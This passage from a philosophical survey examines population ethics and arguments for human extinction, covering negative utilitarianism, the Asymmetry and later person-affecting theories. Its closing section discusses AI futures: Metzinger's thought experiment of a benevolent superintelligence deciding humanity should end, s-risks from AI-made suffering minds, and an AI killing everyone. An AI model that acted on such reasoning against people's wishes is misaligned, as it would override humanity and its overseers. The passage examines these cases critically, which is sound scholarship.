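Smart admitted that the example does not quite work against Popper, who also wanted people to tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if the world were destroyed. But Popper could deny that tyranny is wrong only because it causes suffering, and then the ruler would have a reason not to use the weapon.

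The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955 for his own view that nothing good can make up for certain evils. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces the objection from Hedenius to recent critics and observes that much of its force comes from the violence it describes. Toby Ord, for example, wrote in 2013 that a thorough negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". None of the five options involves killing, so a reader can be appalled by Smart's ruler without having a view on whether Empty is better than Free.

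Negative utilitarianism does treat the killing differently from victim-based theories, which count the massacre of a hundred present people as 500 units of harm. It gives this loss no weight if the killing is painless, because lost happiness isn't suffering. If each victim would otherwise have suffered one more unit before a natural death, it ranks the massacre 100 units above a quiet extinction.

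### Three ways to put suffering first

We can apply these views to the five options by reusing the split from the discussion of Fehige, in which someone at +8 has ten good units and two bad. If the bad units are suffering, a negative utilitarian adds them up and ranks the options as Fehige does.

A second kind of view gives only some suffering priority over any amount of happiness. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) defines a version based on lifetime welfare. On this version, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes an outcome worse, however many good lives are added with it. Philosophers call such a priority "lexical" because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Mogensen's definition doesn't cover outcomes without terrible lives, so we can use the total view for those. We can also suppose that a life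 at −8 counts as terrible.

On a third kind of view, nothing has positive value. Knutsson and Vinding ask readers to picture empty space and see nothing missing from it. They think a life can be at best flawless, and that people who say they feel great mean they feel better than usual. On this view, nobody is really at +8. If suffering is the only flaw, we can leave out the good units, and the ranking matches the negative utilitarian's.

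| Option | Units of suffering in later lives | Rank if only suffering counts | Rank if one life at −8 outweighs any good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Free | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed | 208 | 3 | 5 |
| Oppressed | 500 | 4 | 2 |
| Miserable | 800 | 5 | 4 |

The lexical view ranks Mixed last because one life at −8 outweighs both the 99 happy lives and the hundred lives at −4 in Miserable. If only lives at −10 or below had this priority, the lexical view would give the same ranking as the total view.

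The first and third views produce the same ranking, but the first is a theory of right action and the third is a theory of value. Someone can deny that anything is good and still think it wrong to destroy anything. The evidence for the third view is also weak. Knutsson reports that at the high points of his life he feels relief but never anything above neutral, while many other people report feelings above neutral. He allows that he and they may only be labelling similar experiences differently, and he doubts that further argument would settle the matter.

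Milder suffering-focused views give happiness some weight. Suppose each unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness. Free then ranks above Empty as long as *k* is below 5, and Mixed as long as *k* is below about 4.8, but Oppressed only if *k* is below 1.4. Counting suffering double is therefore enough to put extinction above Oppressed without putting it above either of the mostly happy futures. (These limits depend on how much suffering we stipulated in each life.)

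Knutsson lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among the philosophers who endorse the world-destruction argument, yet the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes them describing themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family". The existence of milder views may explain this combination.

### Agony inside a good life

Under the Asymmetry, a life counts against an outcome only if the life is bad overall. On many suffering-focused views, suffering in good lives also counts against it. Suppose that in a future called Scarred, a hundred later people each have eighteen good units and ten bad ones, with all the bad ones coming from a few days of agony caused by an illness that then disappears. Everyone in Scarred has a net welfare of +8.

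On the simplest Asymmetry, Scarred ties with Empty because nobody has a bad life. Scarred also involves no harm on the harm-minimising view if Empty is the only alternative. Mogensen's lexical view doesn't count against Scarred, since it applies only to lives that are terrible as a whole. But Scarred contains 1,000 units of suffering, so a negative utilitarian ranks it below Empty and even below Miserable. A negative utilitarian also ranks Scarred below Mixed, which contains only 208 units of suffering, whereas the Asymmetry ranks Scarred above Mixed because Mixed contains one bad life.

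In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) argues that extreme suffering has supreme importance in any life. On this view, if the agony in Scarred is extreme enough, no additional happiness could make Scarred better than Empty.

Knutsson and Vinding support this priority by appealing to the judgment of the person suffering, who may find the agony unbearable and deny that anything could make up for it. Their argument therefore has a victim too, but the victim is a person at one moment rather than a person whose whole life is bad. Once the agony has passed, the same person may say that life was worth it. People in agony know better how bad it is, but they are poorly placed to weigh everything else in their lives. I wouldn't give either judgment complete authority over the other. Knutsson and Vinding's appeal is most convincing for people who die in agony, because they never get to look back.

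A suffering-focused view can also be impersonal. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for such a view, because we can compare the amounts of suffering with and without a policy even if the policy changes who will exist.

But concern for suffering differs from concern for oppression. If a regime drugged the hundred people in Oppressed so that they never suffered, a negative utilitarian would rank their future as equal to Empty. Under a theory with a threshold for freedom, all of them would still be victims.

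### How one terrible life could outweigh any number of good ones

Mogensen does not endorse the lexical view, but shows that it follows from assumptions many people find plausible. We can set out the argument with illustrative numbers:

1. Ten billion lives of torture are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many excellent lives we add to a world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living would make the whole addition bad.
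3. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million barely bad lives. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten billion million barely bad ones, which contradicts line 1. The same reasoning works for any other number, so one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
4. By line 2, enough barely bad lives outweigh any given group of excellent lives. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it also outweighs the excellent ones.

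The argument requires that we can always say which of two populations is at least as good, and that the comparison doesn't depend on who else exists. Broome's reading of neutrality is already incompatible with the first assumption. Without that assumption, one tortured life may no longer be enough for the argument, but ten billion still are. Dropping it therefore does little to protect a long future from the argument. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, and if each had a one in 10¹⁸ risk of a tortured life, we would expect ten billion such lives.

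A supporter of the total view can reject line 1, because on that view enough slightly bad lives are worse than any fixed amount of torture. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can instead reject line 2 and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones could outweigh them. Both options have drawbacks, as does the lexical conclusion.

Some philosophers find direct support for the lexical view in stories like Ursula K. Le Guin's about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers object to using the child. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not depend on the torment, but a rescue would destroy the city. In that case, Mogensen would no longer feel that the city's happiness was too little to justify letting the suffering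 continue. Nobody uses the miserable person in Mixed either, so sympathy with those who leave Omelas is poor evidence that Empty is better.

### Killing people to replace them

Knutsson's main reply to Smart is that traditional utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, faces a similar objection. Suppose the world has become a paradise without suffering, and its future welfare will total 800. Someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose welfare would total 801. A traditional utilitarian would have to say that this is right. Dale Jamieson described such a "replacement argument" in 1984. Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since, although they still cite Smart's objection.

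In another version, the replacements are so numerous that they have more total happiness and more total suffering than the people they replace. Negative utilitarianism forbids this killing because it increases suffering, but traditional utilitarianism can require it.

Knutsson argues that killing to prevent suffering is generally less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His examples of killing to prevent suffering include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to kill members of the public. These examples don't support the ruler's killings very well, because the animal is in severe pain and the attacker is dangerous, while most of the ruler's victims want to live and threaten nobody.

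The matching objection is more successful in its limited aim. A philosopher who gives up negative utilitarianism because it could require killing everyone has no reason to adopt traditional utilitarianism, which could require that too. But this comparison only covers killing. If humanity dies out without anyone being killed, the total view ranks Free above Empty, while negative utilitarianism still ranks Empty first, so the matching objection doesn't support that ranking.

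The philosopher Thomas Hurka tests the ranking with a case that involves no killing. We can create billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or create nothing. A negative utilitarian would create nothing, which Hurka thinks is absurd. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories have worse implications, and that nobody faces such choices in practice, since the effort of creating happy populations could go into relieving extreme suffering instead. The second point explains why the case may have little practical importance, but doesn't show which world is better. Someone who gives priority only to extreme suffering has a simpler answer, since that priority doesn't cover a brief toothache.

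### Why an empty world might be better

In an essay on empty worlds, Knutsson (2016) separates claims of different strength. One is Fehige's claim that nothing could be better than an empty world. A weaker claim is that good things later cannot make up for horrors, such as torture, that will almost certainly happen soon. Given a lexical view, this claim requires no forecast beyond the next few years. Someone could also accept that happiness can outweigh suffering but expect the future to contain more bad than good.

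Parfit argued that we should not end human history even if the near future will be bleak, because the further future might be good, and that our children could decide for themselves to bear the burden for humanity's sake. Knutsson answers that many children will die in terrible ways before they can form an opinion, and that some adults would refuse. This seems right, and it means Parfit has to say that a good future can justify suffering that the victims never agree to.

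Knutsson's other main reply is that each extra generation brings a risk of something much worse than an empty world, such as a tyrannical world government or an unstoppable artificial intelligence. This is a reason to fear the future, but the future could also be very good, so a supporter of the total view could accept the risk and still favour survival.

Animals could change the comparison even for someone who counts happiness and suffering equally. Knutsson reports two experts' ratings of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10. Both rated caged hens very low, at −8 and −7, but for chickens raised for meat, one gave 3 and the other −8. There are so many of these chickens that which rating is right could determine whether farm animals as a whole have lives worth living.

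Vinding asks whether we would press a button to create a world that contains the worst suffering in ours. If we would hesitate, we should also hesitate to call it absurd to think a painless end to sentient life would be better than letting such suffering continue. The comparison gives the ranking some support, but ending a world, unlike creating one, overrides the wishes of those who live in it. Vinding does not claim that the two acts are morally equivalent.

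Vinding also imagines a future population of 10³² in which 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy and the remaining 10²⁴ people live in extreme suffering. He criticises MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for not discussing whether happiness could outweigh suffering on such a scale. MacAskill argues in the book that any good argument for the badness of creating a life of suffering would also support the goodness of creating a flourishing one. Vinding replies that some arguments support only the first claim. One, which resembles Benatar's, holds that missing pleasure is a problem only if somebody is deprived of it. This refutes MacAskill's claim about *any* argument, but he can still reject the premise that missing happiness matters only when somebody is deprived of it.

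### Whether the ranking licenses destruction

Knutsson and Vinding both reject violence. Knutsson thinks it is fine to argue that people should stop having children, or that humanity should not spend resources on ensuring its own survival, but not to advocate force. Vinding is committed to non-violence except in defence against aggressors.

Some suffering-focused philosophers rule out destruction directly. Jamie Mayerfeld holds that no amount of bliss can justify letting one being endure lifelong torture, but he is sure that it is wrong to seek the end of sentient life, even painlessly. Clark Wolf suggests that a duty not to kill could override the duty to relieve suffering. Such duties would forbid Smart's ruler from destroying the world, but they don't imply that the populated world is better. According to Knutsson, Wolf ranks outcomes first by their misery and uses other principles only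 to break ties.

Changing what counts as bad can also block the argument for killing. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Knutsson and Vinding mention that death might be bad in itself or because it frustrates a wish to live. If so, the painless massacre could rank below a quiet extinction. Empty would still rank first among the five options, because present people live out their lives in it and people who never exist have no needs or wishes to frustrate.

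What would follow human extinction could change the ranking of real futures. Without humans there might be more wild animals, many of which suffer, and nobody to help them. Another species might evolve on Earth and spread through space, or an alien civilisation might use the resources humans had left, and either could cause more suffering than humans would. But extinction would also prevent humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth. Vinding thinks this uncertainty is a strong reason not to try to end civilisation. The uncertainty doesn't affect Empty in our example, because we stipulated that nobody comes afterwards and left animals out.

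Vinding argues that a minority with unusual values should cooperate with people who hold other values. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat each plan to give $1,000 to their own party. Both may prefer to give the money to a charity they both support, since the party donations would largely cancel out. Likewise, people who want to minimise suffering can work with people who want humanity to flourish, because both want to avoid the worst futures, including s-risks. An attempt to end the world would destroy trust between the two groups and, if it failed, could leave a more hostile world with less concern for suffering.

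Vinding also quotes an anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, which argues that the gap between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the gap between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. Suppose a decent future contains one unit of suffering, a terrible one contains 1,000, and the chance of the terrible one is 10 per cent. Expected suffering is 100.9. If cooperation lowers that chance to 9 per cent, expected suffering falls to 90.91. If instead an attempt to end humanity has a 5 per cent chance of success, and failure raises the chance of a terrible future to 20 per cent, expected suffering rises to about 191, so even a strict negative utilitarian should cooperate.

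These figures don't make a decent future better than an empty one, because a quiet extinction that was certain to succeed would reduce expected suffering to zero. With the same penalty for failure, an attempt would produce less expected suffering than cooperation if its chance of success exceeded about 55 per cent. Real plots would probably have a far lower chance, and people who believed otherwise would have good reason to distrust their own calculations.

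Knutsson considers the related reply that utilitarians should adopt habits and rules that would keep them from ever killing everyone. He finds it unsatisfactory for both kinds of utilitarian, because the act could still be right in a particular case, and it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to do it. The appeal to cooperation is similarly limited. It gives people without reliable weapons a good reason to improve the future instead of trying to end it, but Smart's ruler has a weapon that cannot fail and would have nobody left to cooperate with afterwards.

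## 2019 to 2025: judging the choice by each person's prospects

A generation that could be the last knows that if it has children, some of its descendants will be miserable, but not which ones. Holtug's argument for extinction compares the resulting world with an empty one. Melinda Roberts and Teruji Thomas instead consider the prospects the choice gives each person who might live. If every such person has a good chance of a good life, continuing humanity may be permissible even if it leads to a worse world.

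### A distant planet

Roberts takes a case from a 2024 paper by McMahan on human extinction, in which we can either populate a distant planet with a great many people or leave it empty. It is statistically certain that most settlers would have lives well worth living and that far fewer would have bad ones. Roberts assigns the good lives a value of +10 and the bad ones −10.

McMahan argues, much as Sikora did, that the Asymmetry implies that we must not populate the planet, because nothing offsets the misery of the badly off. He thinks we are required to populate it, so he rejects the half of the Asymmetry about happy lives. He extends the argument to humanity's survival, writing that unless enough good lives can offset the bad ones, "the balance of moral reasons may actually favor extinction".

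In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) had already called extinction the worst tragedy with more than a negligible chance of happening. He also argued that the Asymmetry fits badly with another common belief. If we must create one of two equally happy people, most of us think it better to create the one who would live to 80 than the one who would live to 60. The only reason to prefer the longer life is the extra happiness in it. McMahan asks how that happiness can count when the alternative is creating someone with a shorter life but not when the alternative is creating nobody. Frick's conditional reasons offer one answer. McMahan also admits that his argument is much weaker if we can compare different people's lives only imprecisely.

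### How weak a reason would be enough

McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, ranks any reason to create happy people as the weakest of four reasons. The strongest is the reason not to harm someone who will exist anyway. The second is the reason not to create someone who would suffer an equal harm, the third is the reason to benefit someone who will exist anyway, and the fourth is the reason to create someone who would enjoy an equal benefit.

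McMahan's extinction paper, as Roberts quotes it, ends with a dilemma about this last reason. If that reason is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, we have a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept.

The dilemma is less severe if weak reasons to create happy people add up. Suppose a unit of happiness in a new life counts for a thousandth of a unit of misery, or of a unit lost by someone who exists anyway. A child at +8 then counts for 0.008, and almost any inconvenience to the parents outweighs that. But a hundred quadrillion such lives count for 800 trillion, while eight billion living people at +8 have only 64 billion units between them. Extinction could therefore be an immense loss even if no couple has a serious duty to reproduce. But present people might then have to sacrifice nearly everything to keep humanity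 going, an implication that troubles Roberts. So weak a reason would also fail to justify choosing Mixed, the future with 99 later people at +8 and one at −8, because the 99 happy lives would count for 0.792 against the 8 units of misery.

### Three camps

In a choice between two worlds, present people have a wellbeing level of +10 in both, while later people live at +10 in one and never exist in the other. Roberts sorts views about this choice into three camps. Antinatalists rank the world with later people lower, and pronatalists such as McMahan rank the world without them lower. Roberts defends restricted neutrality, which holds that neither world is better, provided that no other available outcome would be even better for the later people.

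The proviso responds to Broome's argument that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If a person added at wellbeing 5 could have been added at 6, Roberts ranks adding them at 5 below adding nobody. Oppressed, where a hundred later people live at +2, would therefore rank below Empty if the same people could have lived in Free at +8, but not if Empty were the only alternative. Roberts also suggests a looser proviso that ignores improvements nobody could rightly make.

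Roberts accepts much of McMahan's case, including that people who might never exist matter for their own sakes and that a good life benefits the person who lives it. But under her loss distinction thesis, their losses count only in worlds where they exist. To show that extinction is the worst outcome, McMahan needs these losses to count just as much in worlds where the person never exists.

A compromise is to count the losses of people who never exist but give them less weight. Roberts asks how many happy children we would have to create to make up for letting one child's welfare fall from 10 to zero, and doubts that any number would be enough. With the discount of a thousand to one, a thousand would be enough. Few people would accept that trade, although a supporter of the compromise could still forbid it because it wrongs the existing child.

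### A gamble for each settler

Roberts agrees with McMahan that populating the planet should be at least permissible. She starts with the case of a parent whose child exists whatever the parent does, but will have a lifetime welfare of zero unless the parent acts. Acting will very probably give the child a much better life, but it carries a small chance of a life far below the level worth living. Roberts thinks the parent may take the risk, and that the choice was permissible even if it turns out badly.

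She then considers the planet one settler at a time. Each possible settler is much more likely to have a good life than a bad one, so the gamble is worth taking on that person's behalf, and nobody's happiness has to make up for anyone else's misery. Leaving the planet empty is permissible too, since people who never exist have no losses that count. The parent doesn't have the option of the child never existing, so Roberts can suspect that the parent *must* gamble without concluding that humanity must.

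If a person has a chance *p* of a life at −8 and otherwise lives at +8, their expected welfare is:

8(1 − p) − 8p = 8 − 16p

This turns negative once *p* exceeds one half. In Mixed, *p* is one in a hundred and expected welfare is 7.84, so the gamble looks excellent. If we knew that 60 of the hundred would be miserable, expected welfare would be −1.6 and the reply would no longer excuse creating them. Nor does it excuse creating the people in Miserable, who are all certain to be at −4. The limit on *p* falls if the bad lives are worse or the good ones less good. It is one in eleven if the bad lives are at −80, and one in five in a tyranny where the lucky live at +2 and the unlucky at −8. These limits match those of greedy neutrality, because when everyone faces the same odds, each person's expected welfare equals the group's average. A rule more cautious than expected welfare would lower the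 limits, and Roberts leaves open which rule is right.

Oppressed passes the test because everyone in it is certain to have +2. But someone who thinks that people should have at least 5 can apply the test to that standard instead, in which case Mixed still passes and Oppressed fails. If a future has a chance *q* of becoming Oppressed and will otherwise be Free, each person's expected welfare is 8 − 6*q*, which is above 5 as long as *q* is less than 1/2.

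### Knowing that the result will be worse

Roberts thinks it is permissible to populate the planet, but she ranks the populated planet below the empty one because it is worse for the miserable settlers, while the empty planet is worse for nobody who exists in that outcome. She sees nothing odd in this, because if the parent's gamble fails, the result is also worse than if the parent had done nothing.

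But the parent doesn't know that the gamble will fail, whereas anyone who populates the planet knows beforehand that the result will rank below leaving it empty. The parent's case is closer to a planet with a 99 per cent chance that all the settlers live at +8 and a 1 per cent chance that all live at −8. Each settler's expected welfare is again 7.84, yet the planet would probably contain no victims. If only each person's prospects matter, this planet and Mixed are equally acceptable. Someone who objects to guaranteeing a victim can accept the shared gamble and still reject Mixed.

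Roberts could reply that we owe consideration to people, not worlds, and that we often accept policies sure to harm someone. A vaccine that kills one recipient in a million may be in everyone's interest before anyone knows whom it will kill. However, the recipients already exist and would be exposed to a disease without the vaccine. The parent in Roberts's example also rescues a child from a life at zero wellbeing. A possible settler faces nothing comparable if we leave the planet empty.

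This creates a problem for Roberts's own theory. She holds that a gain matters only if it reverses a loss that matters, and a settler who never exists has no such loss. The settler's likely happiness then seems unable to offset the risk of misery, which is how Vetter concluded that we should never have children. To avoid that conclusion, Roberts must hold that happiness can justify a risk without being a reason to create anyone. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, found a similar assumption behind the Asymmetry, that the goods in a new life cancel the bads in the same life but provide no reason to create it. Roberts's reply extends this cancelling from one actual life to all the lives a person might have. The extension is modest, but McMahan thought the original assumption looked ad hoc, and the loss distinction thesis doesn't explain it.

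### From one person to a population

Thomas accepts that happy lives can justify creating people without requiring us to do so, and tries to build complete theories of the Asymmetry that handle uncertainty. In one of his examples, we can create Eve and then toss a coin. She will have a welfare of 100 if it lands on heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. A rule that minimises expected harm forbids creating her, because creating her carries a small chance of harm and not creating her carries none. Thomas rejects this as a radical form of antinatalism. His rough view is that we may but need not create people whose lives would be good in expectation, and should not create people whose lives would be bad in expectation.

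He then connects this judgment to groups with both good and bad lives. Suppose we can create three people, and each row of the table is equally likely.

| Possible result | Ann | Bea | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat is unlucky | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea is unlucky | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Ann is unlucky | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Whatever happens, two people will be at 10 and one at −1. If it doesn't matter *who* has which life, this choice is equivalent to creating a group that we know will contain two happy people and one unhappy one. But each person has a two-in-three chance of 10 and a one-in-three chance of −1, for an expected welfare of about 6.3. If only each person's odds matter, and not how many people face them, the choice is also equivalent to creating one person with those odds.

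Anyone who accepts these principles and permits the gamble for one person must therefore permit the mixed group. This rules out the attractive position that couples may take a small risk of having a miserable child but humanity should die out because some descendants are sure to be miserable. Keeping that position requires rejecting one of the principles. The best candidate is the idea that only each person's odds matter, since the objection to a guaranteed victim already conflicts with it.

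### Whose prospects they are

Before anyone is conceived, it isn't clear whose prospects we are judging. If we identify the later people in Mixed by order of birth, each has a 1 per cent chance of misery. If we identify them by how their lives go, one of them is certain to be miserable. Thomas, drawing on work by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, argues that it is hard to justify favouring one way of identifying people over the others. He takes this as support for treating a gamble and a mixed group alike, but it also makes it less clear what Roberts means by each person's prospects.

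If we identify people by the sperm and egg they come from, the gamble reply excuses misery caused by accidents or bad government, but not misery that was inevitable from conception. Misery sometimes has a genetic cause, and if the rare disease in Beckstead's case did, the people who had it would never have had a chance of a good life. A large enough population would almost certainly include some of them.

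Roberts can answer that prospects depend on what we know when we choose, and that we don't know which sperm will meet which egg. This is reasonable, but it makes a settler's prospects a statistic about the population, so the reply seems less about individuals than it did at first.

Any particular possible person is also extremely unlikely to exist. Thomas shows that two obvious ways of allowing for this fail. If we count non-existence as a welfare of zero, making a happy person's existence more likely counts as a benefit, which violates the Asymmetry. If we instead consider only how well off someone would be if they existed, it seems better to create Eve for certain with a welfare of −10 than to run a tiny risk of creating her at −11. Neither problem affects whether a settler's prospects are good or bad, because a small chance of existing shrinks expected welfare without changing its sign.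 The problems arise when we compare uncertain futures, as any real decision about extinction requires.

### Extinction risk under four theories

Thomas offers four theories, which differ in two ways. Wide theories require us to prefer happier future people even if they are different individuals, and narrow theories don't. Soft theories let the happiness of new people justify a cost to people who exist anyway, while hard theories forbid any such cost. In all four, happy lives can cancel an objection to creating a population but can't become a reason for creating it. On the narrow, soft theory, for example, the case for choosing a populated future over Empty is:

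(change in present people's welfare + total welfare of miserable later people), offset by total welfare of happy later people

"Offset" means the last term can raise a negative figure to zero but no higher. For Mixed, the figure in brackets is −8, and the happy lives' 792 units raise it to zero, so we may choose either Mixed or Empty. For Miserable, the figure is −400 and nothing offsets it, so we must choose Empty.

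Thomas handles choices among several futures with a method from voting theory. Roughly, it excludes an option if stronger reasons lead away from it than lead back to it. This solves Hutchinson's problem, in which harm-minimisation required creating nobody because each of two good futures could have been better for somebody. Thomas's method excludes the future with less total welfare and permits either the other future or creating nobody.

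Thomas then applies the theories to a choice about humanity's long-term future. The status quo will probably lead to a great future of 10²⁰ flourishing people. It also carries a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future with just as many people, whose lives are barely worth living on average and sometimes bad. At the same cost to ourselves, we can replace either the possible extinction or the possible drab future with a great one. Thomas assumes that both options have the same expected total welfare, and that the misery we might prevent in the drab future outweighs the cost. The last column of the table gives his results, after the columns for two choices among the futures from our earlier example.

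| Theory | Free at a small cost to present people, or Empty | Free or Oppressed, with different later people | Keep the status quo, prevent extinction or prevent the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either | Either | Prevent extinction or the drab future |
| Narrow, hard | Empty | Either | Prevent the drab future |
| Wide, hard | Empty | Free | Prevent the drab future |
| Wide, soft | Either | Free | Prevent extinction or the drab future |

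None of the theories allows us to keep the status quo or requires us to prevent extinction. They all permit us to prevent the drab future, mainly because it might contain so many bad lives. Thomas concludes that many versions of the Asymmetry support sacrifices now to reduce the number and severity of bad lives later. This conclusion depends on his assumptions about the drab future. If everyone in it had a life barely worth living, the narrow theories would no longer give us a reason to prefer a better future, since different people would live in it.

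### Are the advantages real?

Person-affecting views appeal to many people because they don't require us to create happy people instead of helping those who already exist. On the total view, the present generation might have to make everyone's life barely worth living to raise the chance of a vast and wonderful future by less than one in a million. Thornley argues that this advantage of person-affecting views is largely illusory.

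Thornley's argument uses a science-fiction case in which surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body. If they don't, she will have a welfare of 80. If they do, she will have a welfare of 70 before the operation, and afterwards two people with all her memories and character, Lefty and Righty, will each have 100. If a theory treats Lefty and Righty as additional people whose happiness gives us no reason to create them, it favours leaving Anna undivided. Yet dividing seems better for her, since she continues in two people in every way that could matter. Thornley thinks the theory therefore loses the concern for people that made it attractive.

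If the theory instead counts their welfare as it counts Anna's, the old problems return. In a world where people reproduced by dividing, the theory could require the present generation to give up almost everything for a tiny chance of a long future full of their successors. It could also prefer a huge number of barely good lives, produced by repeated division, to a smaller number of wonderful ones.

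The weakest part of this argument is the claim that these results are as bad as the originals. A sacrifice for people who continue your own life resembles prudence more than charity, and Thornley admits to having no further argument on this point. But the case still challenges Roberts's reply, which depends on a sharp difference between risking one person's misery for that person's own happiness and causing one person's misery for someone else's happiness. If Lefty is miserable and Righty is happy, it is hard to say which has happened.

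Thornley also lists problems that only person-affecting views face, including one suggested by a journal referee. Suppose that present people will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but future generations will exist only if you endure the small pain of scratching your finger. If we consider only welfare, hard views require you not to scratch it, however many wonderful lives would follow, and soft views allow you not to. The gamble reply doesn't solve this problem, because it makes continuing humanity permissible but gives no reason to do it.

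## AI futures under each kind of theory, 2017 to 2026

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in every field, that decides out of kindness that humanity should end.

### A benevolent machine that favours extinction

Metzinger, a German philosopher, imagines the machine without the defects that AI safety researchers usually worry about. It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, and people accept that it reasons about ethics better than they do. When it studies conscious creatures, it finds that they suffer much more than they can notice, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems. It also finds that suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, which makes it more than the opposite of happiness. It concludes that people's deepest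 value, which they have never made explicit, is to minimise suffering. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings on Earth.

People would disagree because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, the tendency to do almost anything to stay alive, and he expects them to go to war with the machine. He does not estimate how likely the scenario is. He offers it as a thought experiment to show that an AI could arrive at antinatalism through moral insight rather than a programming error.

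Existence bias supports the machine's conclusion less than it seems to. A drive to stay alive might explain why miserable people cling to life, but people with good lives have it too, so it isn't evidence that lives are bad. That claim depends on the machine's discovery about suffering, which Metzinger stipulates and admits might be false. He also describes a "Scenario 2", in which the AI helps people change their brains so that their lives go well. Wild animals would still suffer, but the case for ending humanity would be much weaker. A machine that gave happiness no weight could still rank such a future no higher than an empty one.

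In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If it infers values from people's actual choices, it can never identify those choices as biased. If it works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, its makers must first decide how to resolve conflicts among their inclinations. An antinatalist verdict would partly reflect these decisions. Gloor thinks people might accept it if the machine could persuade them by honest argument alone.

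This is a good reason not to defer to the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine is wrong. Gloor finds merit in the idea of existence bias and sees many reasons to give suffering priority, but he recommends aiming for a future that has very broad support, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support probably rules out universal antinatalism. He compares complaining about traces of suffering in a utopia to a spoiled child's complaint about the colour of a new car. A person could accept Gloor's recommendation as a fair compromise and still privately rank the empty world first.

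### Futures worse than extinction

Gloor wants safeguards because a failed attempt at utopia might leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. S-risks are risks of severe suffering far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far.

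On severity, Sotala and Gloor start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death, and reason that a civilisation could likewise suffer a fate worse than its own end. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed considered being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. These were predictions about conditions the patients might face, but some people already in terrible conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

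They distinguish three kinds of outcome. The table adds a comparison of each with Empty, the future in which nobody comes after present people. The comparison assumes that happy and miserable lives are equally intense.

| Outcome | What happens | Total view | Simplest Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | A fraction of a huge population suffers horribly | Can be better than Empty | Worse than Empty |
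| Net suffering | At some time, miserable lives outnumber happy ones | Can be better than Empty if enough happy lives come before or after | Worse than Empty |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all of time | Worse than Empty | Worse than Empty |

The theories differ on the first two rows. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them were miserable, that would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today. A supporter of the total view could accept this misery for the sake of the happy lives. On the simplest version of the Asymmetry, happy lives count for nothing, so the outcome would be an unmatched disaster.

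A superintelligence could cause such an outcome without wanting to hurt anyone. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI might build worker machines that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to direct them. Happiness seems to encourage people to play, build skills and form friendships, which a tightly controlled worker wouldn't need, so the AI might leave it out. An AI could also simulate people in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

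A superintelligence could also prevent suffering that people would otherwise cause. Competition might favour anxious, overworked minds if they were more productive, and sadists might use advanced technology to torture victims indefinitely. An AI with complete control could stop both, but the same control would make a tyranny permanent, so the result depends heavily on the AI's values.

There is little evidence on how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor point out that better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible and that industrial methods produced factory farming. These examples show that technology can increase suffering when its users are indifferent to the victims, but not how often that will happen in a civilisation with far more wealth and better substitutes for forced labour. Sotala and Gloor also discuss the counterargument that almost nobody wants suffering for its own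 sake, so even a weak preference for happiness could lead a rich civilisation to produce much more happiness. Their case that s-risks deserve attention is stronger than their case that s-risks are about as likely as extinction.

### The killing and the emptiness afterwards

Suppose an AI kills everyone and leaves no conscious being behind. Philosophers who write about extinction hold three main kinds of view about this outcome. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. On further-loss views, it is also bad because it prevents what would have come later, such as happy lives, art and a complete science. On pro-extinctionist views, a world with nobody left is better than one in which humanity continues.

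| View | An AI violently kills everyone | An AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children | Nobody is left |
|---|---|---|---|
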